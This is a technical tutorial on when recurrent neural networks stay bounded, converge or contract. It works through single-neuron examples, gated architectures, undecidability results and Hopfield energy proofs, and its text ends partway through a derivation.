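# Stability of recurrent neural networks: when their dynamics are bounded and can be analysed

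## What a recurrent network can do over time, and what a guarantee can say

A recurrent neural network feeds the numbers it computes at one moment back in as part of its input at the next. Unlike a feedforward network, which stops once it has produced an output, it keeps running. Even under a constant input, its activity may settle to a steady value, repeat a cycle, wander without ever repeating, or grow without limit. Neuroscientists use these networks to model neural circuits, and engineers use them to process sequences, model machines from recorded data and control those machines. Anyone who relies on a recurrent network usually needs to know in advance which kind of activity to expect. The tools for predicting this come from dynamical systems theory and control theory.

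The state x is a vector with one number per neuron, which the network carries from one moment to the next. The weight matrix W holds the connection strengths, and its entry in row i and column j multiplies the signal from neuron j to neuron i. The activation function f acts on each neuron separately. Two common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from -1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both have a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere, and many stability tests use no other property of f. The vector b holds whatever comes from outside the network, whether a fixed bias or a changing input.

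The activation can sit outside the weights or inside them, and time can run in steps or continuously, which gives four equations. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, treat all four side by side:

| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate form | x(k+1) = f(Wx(k) + b) | dx/dt = -x + f(Wx + b) |
| Hopfield form | x(k+1) = W f(x(k)) + b | dx/dt = -x + W f(x) + b |

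In discrete time the network replaces its state at every step. In continuous time the state changes gradually, as the term -x pulls it towards zero and the other term pushes it elsewhere. The names of the two forms reflect what the state represents in a model of the brain. Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) explain in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* that, with a non-negative activation, a state of the firing-rate form that starts non-negative stays non-negative and so can be read as a firing rate, whereas the Hopfield state can take either sign and corresponds to a membrane potential.

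If b is constant and x obeys the firing-rate equation, then y = Wx + b obeys the Hopfield equation with the same W and b. If b varies, the continuous-time equation for y has an extra term, the rate of change of b, so results for one form do not automatically carry over to the other.

### Long-run behaviour and the tools for describing it

A trajectory is the path the state takes from a given start. A fixed point is a state that does not change. In the firing-rate form, it satisfies x = f(Wx + b) in both discrete and continuous time. A limit cycle is a closed path that the state traverses repeatedly and that nearby trajectories approach. Under chaos, the state stays within bounds but never repeats, and two trajectories that start close together soon follow unrelated paths. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and do not leave. It can be a fixed point, a limit cycle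 or a chaotic set. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up on it. Halici, in the lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks*, accordingly sorts networks with fixed weights and inputs into convergent, oscillatory and chaotic ones, and notes that changing the weights or the input moves both the attractors and the boundaries of their basins.

A linear approximation of the network near a fixed point can show whether that point attracts nearby states. The matrix of this linear system is the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of the right-hand side with respect to each component of the state. For the firing-rate form, the Jacobian is DW in discrete time and DW - I in continuous time, where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of f at the fixed point and I is the identity matrix. Small deviations die out in discrete time if every eigenvalue of DW has absolute value below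 1, and in continuous time if every eigenvalue of DW has real part below 1. The continuous-time condition is much easier to meet, since even an eigenvalue of -200 satisfies it.

The Jacobian at a fixed point describes the dynamics only in a neighbourhood of unknown size around that point. A Lyapunov function can cover a larger region. It is a quantity, bounded below, that never increases along any trajectory, and for a whole network it is usually called an energy function. With such a function, we can prove stability without solving the network's equations. There is no general method for finding one, however, and Halici warns that failing to find a Lyapunov function does not make a network unstable.

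### Guarantees from weak to strong

Boundedness is the weakest useful guarantee. It rules out a state that grows without limit but allows any other behaviour, including chaos. A discrete-time firing-rate network with tanh is bounded without further conditions, because every component of its state lies between -1 and 1 after one step.

The next stronger guarantee is that every trajectory converges to some fixed point. This rules out cycles and chaos but still allows different starting states to lead to different fixed points, which some applications require. In an associative memory, for example, the stored items are fixed points. The user supplies an incomplete item as the starting state and reads off the fixed point at which the network settles. The weights may also create unintended fixed points, called "spurious states", and a network that is guaranteed to converge can still settle at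 one of them. Most proofs of convergence use an energy function and assume symmetric weights.

A network may instead have one globally asymptotically stable fixed point, meaning that all starting states lead to it and states that begin close to it stay close. This suits a network that computes an output from an input b, because there are no boundaries between basins of attraction. Halici describes how such a boundary causes trouble when the user always starts the network from the same state and varies b. The resulting fixed point shifts smoothly until the boundary crosses the starting state, and then the output jumps.

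Global stability does not guarantee fast convergence. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) uses the system x(k+1) = x(k)/√(x(k)² + 1), whose state after k steps, starting from s, is s/√(ks² + 1). Every trajectory converges to 0, but from s = 1 the state is still about 0.1 after a hundred steps, and getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

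Contraction guarantees a minimum speed of convergence. A network contracts if any two trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially. In discrete time, a suitable measure of the distance between them is multiplied by at most some factor ρ < 1 at each step; in continuous time, the distance falls at least as fast as e^(-ct) for some c > 0. The definition doesn't require a fixed point, so it also applies when the input varies and there may be no fixed point. If the input is constant, exactly one fixed point exists and all trajectories converge to it exponentially, as Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*.

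Contraction shrinks the gap between trajectories, but the trajectories themselves can still grow without bound. Tran and colleagues give the example x(k+1) = x(k)/2 - k/2 - 1. The gap between any two solutions halves at every step, yet the solution that starts from 0 at k = 0 is x(k) = -k, which is unbounded because the driving term keeps growing in magnitude.

If a linear system is stable without input, its state stays bounded under every bounded input, but this does not hold for nonlinear systems in general. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives the counterexample dx/dt = -x + (x² + 1)u. When u = 0, the state decays to zero from any starting point. When u = 1, the right-hand side is always at least 3/4, and a state that starts at 0 reaches infinity at about t = 2.4.

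Input-to-state stability, the property that Sontag's lecture is about, excludes this. It requires a bound of the form

|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), γ(largest |u|) }.

The term β depends on the starting state and fades to zero with time. The term γ depends only on the size of the input, so eventually the size of the input alone limits the size of the state. When the input is zero, γ is zero and the bound reduces to global asymptotic stability.

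Global stability at zero input and a bounded state for every bounded input do not together guarantee a long-run bound on the state that depends on the input alone. Lecture notes from the University of Bologna, *Handout I* (2024), give the counterexample dx/dt = (sin²u - 1)x. The factor in front of x is never positive, so the state never grows, and at u = 0 it decays to zero. But if u is held at π/2, the factor is zero and the state stays wherever it started, however large that value is.

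A network can be input-to-state stable without contracting, as the single neuron below shows for w = 1. Contraction does imply input-to-state stability for networks of the four kinds above, provided the factor ρ is the same for every input. Suppose two copies of a discrete-time network receive different inputs. At each step, the existing gap between their states shrinks to at most ρ times its size, and the difference in inputs adds at most L times its size, for some constant L. After k steps, the part of the gap due to different starting states has shrunk like ρ^k, and the part due to different inputs is at most L/(1 - ρ) times the largest difference between the inputs. Control theorists call a bound of this type incremental input-to-state stability. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, study it for networks x(k+1) = f(Ax(k) + Bu(k))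 and note that it implies both ordinary input-to-state stability and global stability of the fixed point. An engineer who cannot measure the state of a network with this property can run a second copy on the same inputs from any starting state, and the copy's state will converge to the true one.

### One neuron, worked through

A single neuron with no input, x(k+1) = tanh(wx(k)), is enough to show how most of these guarantees differ. The state 0 is a fixed point for every w, and the slope of the map there is w.

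For w = 0.5, starting at 0.1 gives 0.050, 0.025, 0.012 and so on. The slope of the map never exceeds 0.5, so the distance between any two trajectories at least halves at each step, and the network contracts.

For w = 2 the same start gives 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954, and the state settles at about 0.9575. A negative start leads to -0.9575. Zero is still a fixed point, but only a start at exactly 0 stays there. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) describes how, for a single unit, the stable point at 0 becomes unstable as w increases and two new stable points appear, one above it and one below. At w = 1, where this change happens, the state still converges to 0 from every start, at the same slow rate as in the example from Tran and colleagues, but the unit is no longer contracting.

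For w = -2 the magnitudes are the same as for w = 2, but the sign flips at every step, so the network ends up alternating between 0.9575 and -0.9575. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) derives the same two ways of losing a stable point for the average activity of a large network, where a slope above 1 at the fixed point produces two stable states and a slope below -1 produces an oscillation with period two. With two neurons, stability can also be lost when a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches absolute value 1, a case that *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) includes in its conditions. A single tanh neuron without input cannot do anything more complex than alternate between two values, because its map is either always increasing or always decreasing, so chaos requires more neurons.

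With the same weight in continuous time, the network follows dx/dt = -x + tanh(-2x). Both terms have the opposite sign to x, so the state moves toward 0 from either side without crossing it, and the oscillation disappears. Both versions have 0 as their only fixed point, but in discrete time the state jumps past 0 at each step, whereas in continuous time it slows as it approaches 0. The continuous-time network also contracts, at a rate of at least 1.

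| Network, without input | Long-run behaviour | Strongest guarantee that holds | Input-to-state stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| discrete, w = 0.5 | settles at 0 | contraction | yes |
| discrete, w = 1 | settles at 0, slowly | one globally stable fixed point | yes, but very sensitive |
| discrete, w = 2 | settles at 0.9575 or -0.9575 | convergence to some fixed point | no |
| discrete, w = -2 | alternates between the two | bounded state | no |
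| continuous, w = -2 | settles at 0 | contraction | yes |

The last column applies when an input v enters inside the tanh. A constant input of 0.01 holds the state at about 0.30 when w = 1, but at 0.02 when w = 0.5.

The difference between the last two rows of the table matters when simulating a continuous-time network on a computer. At each step, the simplest method adds h times the rate of change given by the equation to the state: x(k+1) = (1 - h)x(k) + h tanh(-2x(k)). The slope at 0 is 1 - 3h, so the fixed point is stable for h below 2/3. Setting h = 1 gives the discrete-time network. A simulation with too large a step can therefore show an oscillation that the continuous-time network does not have.

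Going from discrete to continuous time is safe for at least one family of contraction tests. Gokhale and colleagues prove that any weight matrix that passes one of their discrete-time tests also passes the corresponding continuous-time test. Some matrices pass only the continuous-time test.

An input can also change the number of fixed points. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) shows that x(k+1) = tanh(wx(k) + v) with positive w has one, two or three fixed points, depending on v. At w = 2 there are three when |v| is below about 0.533 and one when it is above. At v = 1 this neuron has a single globally stable state, so a test at that input alone would miss the one-bit memory that the same weight gives at v = 0. If the state is at 0.9575, holding the input at -1 for three steps takes it below zero, and after the input returns to 0 the state settles at -0.9575.

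### What to settle before choosing a test

Stability depends on whether the network runs in discrete or continuous time. A single linear unit with a recurrent weight of -2 is unstable in discrete time but stable in continuous time, so a stability test for one case cannot be applied to the other without checking that it still holds. A discretised version of a continuous network counts as discrete.

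If the input is constant, we usually want to know whether the state settles, and where. A varying input generally leaves no fixed point to settle at, so we look for contraction or input-to-state stability instead. A result that holds for one constant value of b needs to be checked for other values.

A network's stability can depend on whether it runs alone or in a loop with another system. Gokhale and colleagues stress that connecting nonlinear systems does not in general preserve their stability, and the single neuron shows this. With w = 0.5 it contracts, but if a connected device feeds back v = -2.5x, the combination is tanh(-2x), which oscillates. Conversely, feedback of -1.5x makes the neuron with w = 2 contract, because the combination is tanh(0.5x). For a controller, a certificate for the network alone may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary for the loop to be stable.

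A guarantee can hold for all starting states or only for some. Many useful systems have several attractors, or a safe region with a boundary, and a global test will reject them however well they behave in the region where they operate. For example, the neuron with w = 2 converges to 0.9575 from every positive starting state and from no other.

Finally, a guarantee may have to hold forever or only for a fixed time. Most of the guarantees above concern the long run and allow the state to grow large first. Take two ReLU neurons in the firing-rate form with b = 0, where each feeds back to itself with weight 0.5 and the second also feeds the first with weight 10. All trajectories of this network go to zero, but from the state (0, 1) the first component jumps to 10, stays there for another step, and only then declines. If the plant breaks at 5, knowing the limit is of little use, and one needs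 a bound on every state the network can reach in the next few steps.

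## Checking that the state stays bounded

Boundedness is usually the easiest guarantee to check. For most architectures it follows from the form of the equations, and the bound can be calculated from a few sums over the weights. The table shows how large one component of the state can be in the long run, in discrete time. A "row sum" is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in one row of W, or the total strength of the connections into one neuron.

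| Architecture | What has to hold | Long-run bound on one component |
|---|---|---|
| tanh or sigmoid, firing-rate form | nothing | 1 |
| tanh or sigmoid, Hopfield form | b is bounded | row sum plus the largest size of b |
| GRU | nothing | 1 |
| LSTM, cell state | the input is bounded | 1/(1 - largest forget gate) |
| linear state-space layer, diagonal matrix | entries below 1 in size, bounded input | largest input/(1 - size of the entry) |
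| ReLU | a condition on the weights | depends on the weights |

### Units with a limited range

Just as tanh keeps a firing-rate state between -1 and 1, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(-s)) keeps it between 0 and 1. In continuous time, if a component starts outside this range, its distance from the range shrinks at least as fast as e^(-t).

In the Hopfield form, the weights are applied after the activation. Component i of the state is the sum of the terms w_ij f(x_j) plus b_i, and each f(x_j) is at most 1 in size, which gives the bound in the table. A neuron with incoming weights 3, -2 and 0.5 and a bias of 1 cannot exceed 6.5. Sigmoid outputs are never negative, so with sigmoid units the state lies in aSmaller range, between -1 (the negative weight plus the bias) and 4.5 (the positive weights plus the bias).

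The state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU) also stays in [-1, 1] if it starts there, whatever the weights. For each component of the state, the GRU computes a candidate value r with tanh and a number z between 0 and 1, called a gate, and then sets x(k+1) = z x(k) + (1 - z) r. This is a weighted average of two numbers in [-1, 1], so it lies in [-1, 1]. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, give this argument and also show that a state that starts outside this range enters it after finitely many steps.

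The state can stay inside the box without decaying when the input stops. The same paper's condition for decay is that the largest row sum of the recurrent weights inside the tanh, times an upper bound on the gate that scales the state there, is below 1. For example, one unit without input whose two gates stay at 0.5 follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5 tanh(0.5ux(k)). With u = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the state decays to zero. With u = 4, the product is 2 and the state settles at 0.9575 or -0.9575, as the tanh neuron with w = 2 does.

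### LSTM cells and linear layers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has two state vectors. The hidden state is a gate times a tanh, so it stays between -1 and 1. The cell state c has no such built-in limit. Its update is c(k+1) = f c(k) + i r, where the forget gate f sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value r, the output of a tanh, to add.

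Suppose the forget gate never exceeds 0.95 and the input gate never exceeds 1. Then

|c(k+1)| ≤ 0.95 |c(k)| + 1,

and applying this k times gives

|c(k)| ≤ 0.95^k |c(0)| + (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... + 0.95^(k-1)).

The first term shrinks toward zero, and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 - 0.95) = 20. A cell that starts at zero therefore stays below 20. Without more information about the gates, no smaller bound is possible, because a cell that keeps 95% of its value and gains almost 1 at every step approaches 20.

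To use the formula on a trained network, we need an upper bound on the forget gate. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, compute one from the weights. If the inputs lie in [-1, 1], the gate's argument is at most s, the largest sum for any one unit of the absolute values of its input weights, recurrent weights and bias. The gate is then at most sigmoid(s), which is below 1. They bound the input gate and r in the same way, which gives the sharper limit (input-gate bound × bound on r)/(1 - forget-gate bound).

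So every LSTM with bounded inputs has a bounded cell state, but the bound may be too large to be useful. The expression 1/(1 - sigmoid(s)) equals 1 + e^s, which is about 21 for s = 3 and about 22,000 for s = 10. When s is much above 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds sigmoid(s) to exactly 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

Feeding the bound back into the calculation can tighten it. A bound on the cell state gives a bound slightly below 1 on the hidden state. This lowers s, which in turn lowers the bound on the cell state. If, for every gate, the hidden state contributes 2 to s and everything else together contributes 1, the bound on the cell state goes from 21.1 to 19.3 and then to 19.1, where it stops improving. The gain is fairly small, but it takes almost no computation. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) develops this idea into a shrinking sequence of sets, none of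 which the state can leave.

A linear state-space layer updates its state by x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and is nonlinear only in its output. Without input, the state decays to zero from every starting state if and only if all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. If A is diagonal, each component behaves like an LSTM cell with a fixed forget gate. With a diagonal entry of 0.95, the accumulated input can reach at most 20 times the largest single input, and with 0.999 at most 1,000 times. With an entry of 1, the component sums its inputs, so a constant nonzero input makes it grow without bound.

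If A is not diagonal, its eigenvalues still determine whether the state stays bounded under bounded inputs, but not how large the bound is. Take the earlier pair of neurons with self-weights of 0.5 and a weight of 10 from the second to the first, now without the ReLU. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so if A were diagonal, inputs of size up to 1 would keep both components within 2. With the weight of 10, the second component still stays within 2, but the first can reach (10 × 2 + 1)/(1 - 0.5) = 42.

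When the matrix changes from step to step, the state can grow without bound even if every matrix has only zero eigenvalues. Let A₁ send (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and let A₂ send it to (0, 2x₁). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating them multiplies the state by 4 every two steps. The same growth can occur in a layer that computes its matrix from the input, unless all its matrices are diagonal with entries below some fixed number less than 1. The argument for the LSTM cell still works for such diagonal matrices, but there is no general test for the remaining cases. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) cites a proof by Blondel and Tsitsiklis that boundedness is undecidable for linear systems that switch between several matrices, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for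 every such system.

### ReLU networks

ReLU has no upper limit, so nothing in the architecture keeps the state bounded. A single ReLU neuron with a self-weight of 1.1 and no input multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, so a state that starts at 1 reaches about 13,781 after 100 steps.

A network is bounded under every bounded input if, after its negative weights are replaced with zeros, the spectral radius of its weight matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. This works because all states are non-negative after the first step, so negative weights can only lower the next state. The test is sufficient but not necessary. It ignores how inhibition restrains growth, so some harmless networks fail it. For example, suppose the neuron with self-weight 1.1 excites a second neuron with weight 1, and the second inhibits the first with weight -1. In continuous time and without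 input, every trajectory of this pair decays to zero, because the second neuron's activity rises relative to the first's until it switches the first one off. *Dynamical Stability Conditions for Recurrent Neural Networks* derives two conditions that rule out divergence in networks of this type. At least the first also covers asymmetric weights.

For symmetric weights in continuous time the exact answer is known. Hahnloser and Seung, in *Permitted and Forbidden Sets in Symmetric Threshold-Linear Networks*, study dx/dt = -x + ReLU(Wx + b), which neuroscientists call a threshold-linear network. They call the matrix I - W copositive if

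xᵀ(I - W)x > 0 for every non-negative x other than zero.

If this condition holds, almost all trajectories converge to steady states for every constant b. Otherwise, one can construct a trajectory that grows without limit. *Permitted and forbidden sets in symmetric threshold-linear networks* (2003), by Hahnloser, Seung and Slotine, likewise states the result as an "if and only if". The inequality only has to hold for x with no negative components, because the ReLU network's state never becomes negative. In a linear network, it would have to hold for all x.

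The difference appears in a network of two neurons that have no self-connections and feed each other with weight w. The expression above is then x₁² + x₂² - 2wx₁x₂.

When the two units excite each other with weight w = 1.2, the expression at (1, 1) is 2 - 2.4 = -0.4, so the condition fails. Starting from (1, 1) without input, both activities grow as e^(0.2t) and exceed 22,000 by t = 50.

When the two neurons inhibit each other with w = -1.2, the expression is x₁² + x₂² + 2.4x₁x₂. This is positive for all non-negative states except zero, so the network is bounded for every b. With an input of 1 to each neuron, it settles at (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which neuron starts with the higher activity.

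Both weight matrices have the eigenvalues 1.2 and -1.2, so we can't distinguish the two networks by their eigenvalues alone. Whether the activities stay bounded depends on the eigenvector for 1.2. Under excitation, both activities rise together along it without limit. Under inhibition, one rises while the other falls, and the growth ends when the falling one reaches zero.

Copositivity holds if W has no positive entries or if all eigenvalues of W are below 1, and both conditions are easy to check. In general, confirming copositivity takes a lot of computation. Hahnloser and Seung give an equivalent condition on the eigenvectors of every matrix formed by deleting zero or more neurons from I - W. There are 1,023 such matrices for 10 neurons and about 10^30 for 100 neurons.

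The theorem does not hold in discrete time. If the two mutually inhibiting neurons update in steps and both start at 0 with an input of 1, their state stays bounded but never settles, alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### Why a bounded network can still be unpredictable

A bound on the state is enough to rule out numerical overflow or choose a sensor's range, but the state can still behave in any way within that bound, including chaotically. Morrison, Degeratu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of Emergent Dynamics in Competitive Threshold-Linear Networks*, find conditions under which a threshold-linear network has bounded activity but no steady state, so its activity keeps changing.

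One might hope that a cleverer test would at least tell us whether a given bounded network settles. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that no such test exists, even for very simple networks. They consider

x(k+1) = sat(Ax(k)),

where sat leaves numbers between -1 and 1 alone and replaces anything outside with the nearer of the two limits. This is a firing-rate network without input, and every state lies in the box [-1, 1]ⁿ after one step. Near zero the network is linear, so the eigenvalues of A settle whether small deviations die out. Whether all starting states lead to zero is undecidable: no algorithm can take an arbitrary matrix A of rational numbers and always answer correctly.

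The reason is that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) showed this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* for networks with rational weights and a saturating activation. The network stores the tape's contents in a unit's state q, a base-4 fraction in which the digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. The string "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first symbol, the network computes 4q - 2 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, which gives 1 in this example. To remove that symbol, it computes 4q - 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for "0". Both operations need only a weight, a bias and the activation function, and 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine.

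It follows that we cannot decide in general whether such a network ever reaches an equilibrium from one given starting state, because that would solve the halting problem. Global stability is a question about all starting states, including the many that encode nothing sensible, and it needed a longer proof. Blondel and colleagues start from a theorem by Hooper, published in 1966, that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration of its tape and control unit. Their construction then runs as follows:

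1. Build a map out of sat functions that carries out one step of the machine on two encoded numbers.
2. Add a component that is zero as long as these numbers encode a running machine, and positive once the machine has halted or the numbers encode nothing.
3. Add a second component that starts at 1 and serves as a constant bias. It stays at 1 only while the first added component stays at zero. Otherwise it falls to zero, and then it forces the whole state to zero for good.
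4. The map so far applies several layers of sat per step. Give each layer its own block of units, so that a single large matrix A does the same work over several steps.

The finished network's state goes to zero from every initial state exactly when the machine halts from every configuration. A test for global stability would therefore decide Hooper's question.

We can still recognise stable networks eventually. The procedure first checks that the eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. It then computes where the whole box ends up after 1, 2, 3 and more steps, and stops when the result lies strictly inside the box. From then on the network is linear and decays. The procedure stops for every globally stable network and for no other, but we cannot calculate in advance how long it will take. Blondel and colleagues show that, for infinitely many n, there is a network of n units that always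 reaches zero but needs more than 2ⁿ steps from some starting states. The same is true with any other computable function in place of 2ⁿ. A long simulation that hasn't settled is therefore weak evidence that the network never will.

The same problem arises for ReLU networks, because sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x - 1) - 1. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) reports Korda's observation that the stability of a linear plant under a ReLU controller is also undecidable. Blondel and colleagues' proof does not directly cover tanh, because it relies on sat being exactly linear in the middle and exactly flat outside.

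### Does finite precision help?

The proof does not apply directly to real computers, because it needs numbers with unlimited digits. A network that stores its state in finitely many bits has finitely many states, so every trajectory eventually repeats. One could follow the trajectory from each state and see where it ends up. Siegelmann and Sontag note that their question becomes decidable for units that can only be on or off.

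The number of states limits this algorithm. Two 8-bit units have 65,536 states, which a laptop can check in well under a second. But 100 16-bit units have 2^1600, or roughly 10^481, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. Finite precision makes the question decidable, but this algorithm can't answer it in practice for a network that large. Smarter methods may do much better on particular networks, but decidability alone gives no reason to expect that.

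Rounding also changes the network. The system x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) converges to zero in exact arithmetic. If a computer rounds each result to the nearest multiple of a small step δ, then 9δ becomes 8.55δ, which rounds back to 9δ, so the state never reaches zero. With 16 bits covering the range from -1 to 1, the error is about 0.0003. This will rarely matter, but strictly speaking the rounded system is no longer globally stable at zero.

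*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines versions of stability that allow a numerical tolerance, and shows that even these are undecidable when the problem is unbounded.

### What a usable test looks like

A test that always finishes and never certifies an unstable network must either miss some stable networks or apply only to a special class. One such class is networks with a symmetric matrix A. Blondel and colleagues show that x(k+1) = sat(Ax(k)) is then globally stable exactly when all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. But the problem remains undecidable for nilpotent matrices, those with some power equal to zero, even though all their eigenvalues are zero.

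Most tests in practical use are sufficient conditions, so a network that fails one may still be perfectly stable. How much they miss varies a lot. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, prove that an LSTM is input-to-state stable if its weights satisfy two inequalities, one of which is

(1 + output-gate bound) × forget-gate bound < 1.

The gate bounds come from sums of absolute weights, as above, so neither can be below 1/2. To pass the test, the forget gate must therefore stay below 2/3, which means that a cell that receives nothing new loses more than 98% of its content within ten steps. An LSTM with no recurrent weights and a forget gate fixed at 0.95 fails the test, even though it is input-to-state stable because its cell loses 5% of its content per step. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a newer sufficient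 condition that requires no assumption about the initial cell state. For GRUs, *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) also criticizes stability conditions as conservative, and attributes this to the worst-case bounds on the weights.

When the provable bound is too loose, sampling can give a tighter one with a weaker guarantee. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues trained a five-cell LSTM to model the acidity in a chemical reactor and wanted a limit on its output over 2,000 steps. They calculated that 2,964 random combinations of starting state and input sequence are enough to set a limit that a new random combination exceeds with probability at most 1%. The limit is the largest output in the sample, and the chance that it would be exceeded more often than that is at most one in a million. On the normalised scale the limit was about 1, nearly the same as for the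 simulated reactor. It holds only for inputs drawn in the same way and for those 2,000 steps.

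## Proving convergence when the weights are symmetric

A weight matrix is symmetric if w_ij = w_ji for every pair of neurons, so the two neurons affect each other with the same strength and sign. We can usually define an energy function for such a network, which rules out chaos and almost all cycles. The details depend on whether the neurons update one at a time, all at once or continuously.

### Binary neurons that update one at a time

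Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, studied neurons that are either on or off. Let s_i be +1 if neuron i is on and -1 if it is off, and let

u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j + b_i

be its total input. When its turn comes, the neuron takes the sign of u_i, or keeps its value if u_i is zero. Assume that the weights are symmetric and that no neuron connects to itself. The energy is

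E = -½ Σ_ij w_ij s_i s_j - Σ_i b_i s_i.

A positive weight lowers E when its two neurons agree, and a negative weight lowers E when they differ.

Suppose neuron i updates. Only the terms of E that contain s_i can change. Each pair of neurons appears twice in the double sum, once with w_ij and once with w_ji. These weights are equal, so the factor ½ cancels and the terms containing s_i add up to -s_i u_i. The neuron has no connection to itself, so u_i stays the same if s_i flips. Since s_i has the opposite sign to u_i before a flip and the same sign afterwards, -s_i u_i goes from |u_i| to -|u_i|, and the energy falls by 2|u_i|.

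The network can never return to a state it has left, because the energy would have to rise. There are only 2ⁿ states, so the flipping must eventually stop at a state where no neuron would change if updated.

Take three neurons with w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = -2, w₂₃ = 3 and no outside input, starting from (+,-,+):

| Neuron that updates | Its input | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (+,-,+) | 6 |
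| 2 | 4 | (+,+,+) | -2 |
| 1 | -1 | (-,+,+) | -4 |

The inputs are now -1, 2 and 5, which have the same signs as the three neurons, so the network stays at (-,+,+). The energy would be -6 if all three weights could be satisfied, but they conflict, because neurons 1 and 2 should agree, 2 and 3 should agree, and 1 and 3 should differ. Physicists call such a loop "frustrated". The final state violates only the weakest weight, the one between neurons 1 and 2.

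The proof still holds when neurons have positive self-connections, because these only make it harder for a neuron to flip. It can fail when self-connections are negative. For example, a single neuron with a self-weight of -1 flips at every update, so it never converges.

### Binary neurons that update together

The proof assumes that only one neuron flips at a time. If neurons update simultaneously, the network can alternate between two states forever. For example, when two neurons joined by a weight of 1 start at (+,-), each copies the other's old value at every step, so the state alternates between (+,-) and (-,+). The energy stays at 1, its highest value. The three neurons above behave in the same way. At (+,-,+) their inputs are -3, 4 and -5, so all of them flip, and at the next step they all flip back.

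Longer cycles are impossible. With symmetric weights, binary neurons that update together always end up at a fixed point or in a cycle of two states, whatever their self-connections. Eric Goles and his co-workers did much of the work on such networks, including Pellegrin, Fogelman-Soulié and Goles Chacc (1985), in *Decreasing energy functions as a tool for studying threshold networks*. Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, gives a short proof. It uses an energy that depends on two successive states:

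F(k) = -Σ_ij w_ij s_i(k) s_j(k-1) - Σ_i b_i [s_i(k) + s_i(k-1)].

To see how F changes, subtract F(k) from F(k+1). Symmetry lets us swap i and j in the double sum of F(k), after which both double sums contain the factor s_j(k). The result is

F(k+1) - F(k) = -Σ_i [s_i(k+1) - s_i(k-1)] u_i(k).

We assume for simplicity that no input u_i(k) is ever exactly zero. The new value s_i(k+1) has the sign of u_i(k), so a neuron contributes -2|u_i(k)| to the change in F if its new value differs from its value two steps earlier, and nothing if the two are equal. F therefore falls until the whole state repeats every two steps.

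This theorem also follows from the one-at-a-time result. We make two copies of the neurons, connect neuron i of one copy to neuron j of the other with weight w_ij, and leave out all connections within a copy. Updating a whole copy at once is then the same as updating its neurons one by one. If the copies hold two successive states of the original network, updating them alternately reproduces its dynamics. The doubled network is symmetric and has no self-connections, so it comes to rest, and from then on the original network repeats the two states held in the copies. F is the energy of the doubled network. In the three-neuron example, F is -12 on the two-state cycle, which is lower than its value of -8 at the fixed point (-,+,+).

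### Continuous time

Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the binary result to neurons with a smooth activation. In the notation used here, the network is in Hopfield form:

dx_i/dt = -x_i + Σ_j w_ij f(x_j) + b_i.

Write y_i = f(x_i) for the output of neuron i, and f⁻¹ for the inverse of f, which recovers x_i from y_i. The energy is the binary one, with outputs in place of signs, plus an integral for each neuron:

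E = -½ Σ_ij w_ij y_i y_j - Σ_i b_i y_i + Σ_i ∫₀^{y_i} f⁻¹(v) dv.

1. Differentiate E with respect to one output. Because W is symmetric, ∂E/∂y_i = -Σ_j w_ij y_j - b_i + x_i.
2. The right-hand side is the network equation with its sign reversed, so ∂E/∂y_i = -dx_i/dt.
3. By the chain rule, dE/dt = Σ_i (∂E/∂y_i)(dy_i/dt) = -Σ_i (dx_i/dt)(dy_i/dt).
4. Since dy_i/dt = f′(x_i) dx_i/dt, we get dE/dt = -Σ_i f′(x_i)(dx_i/dt)².

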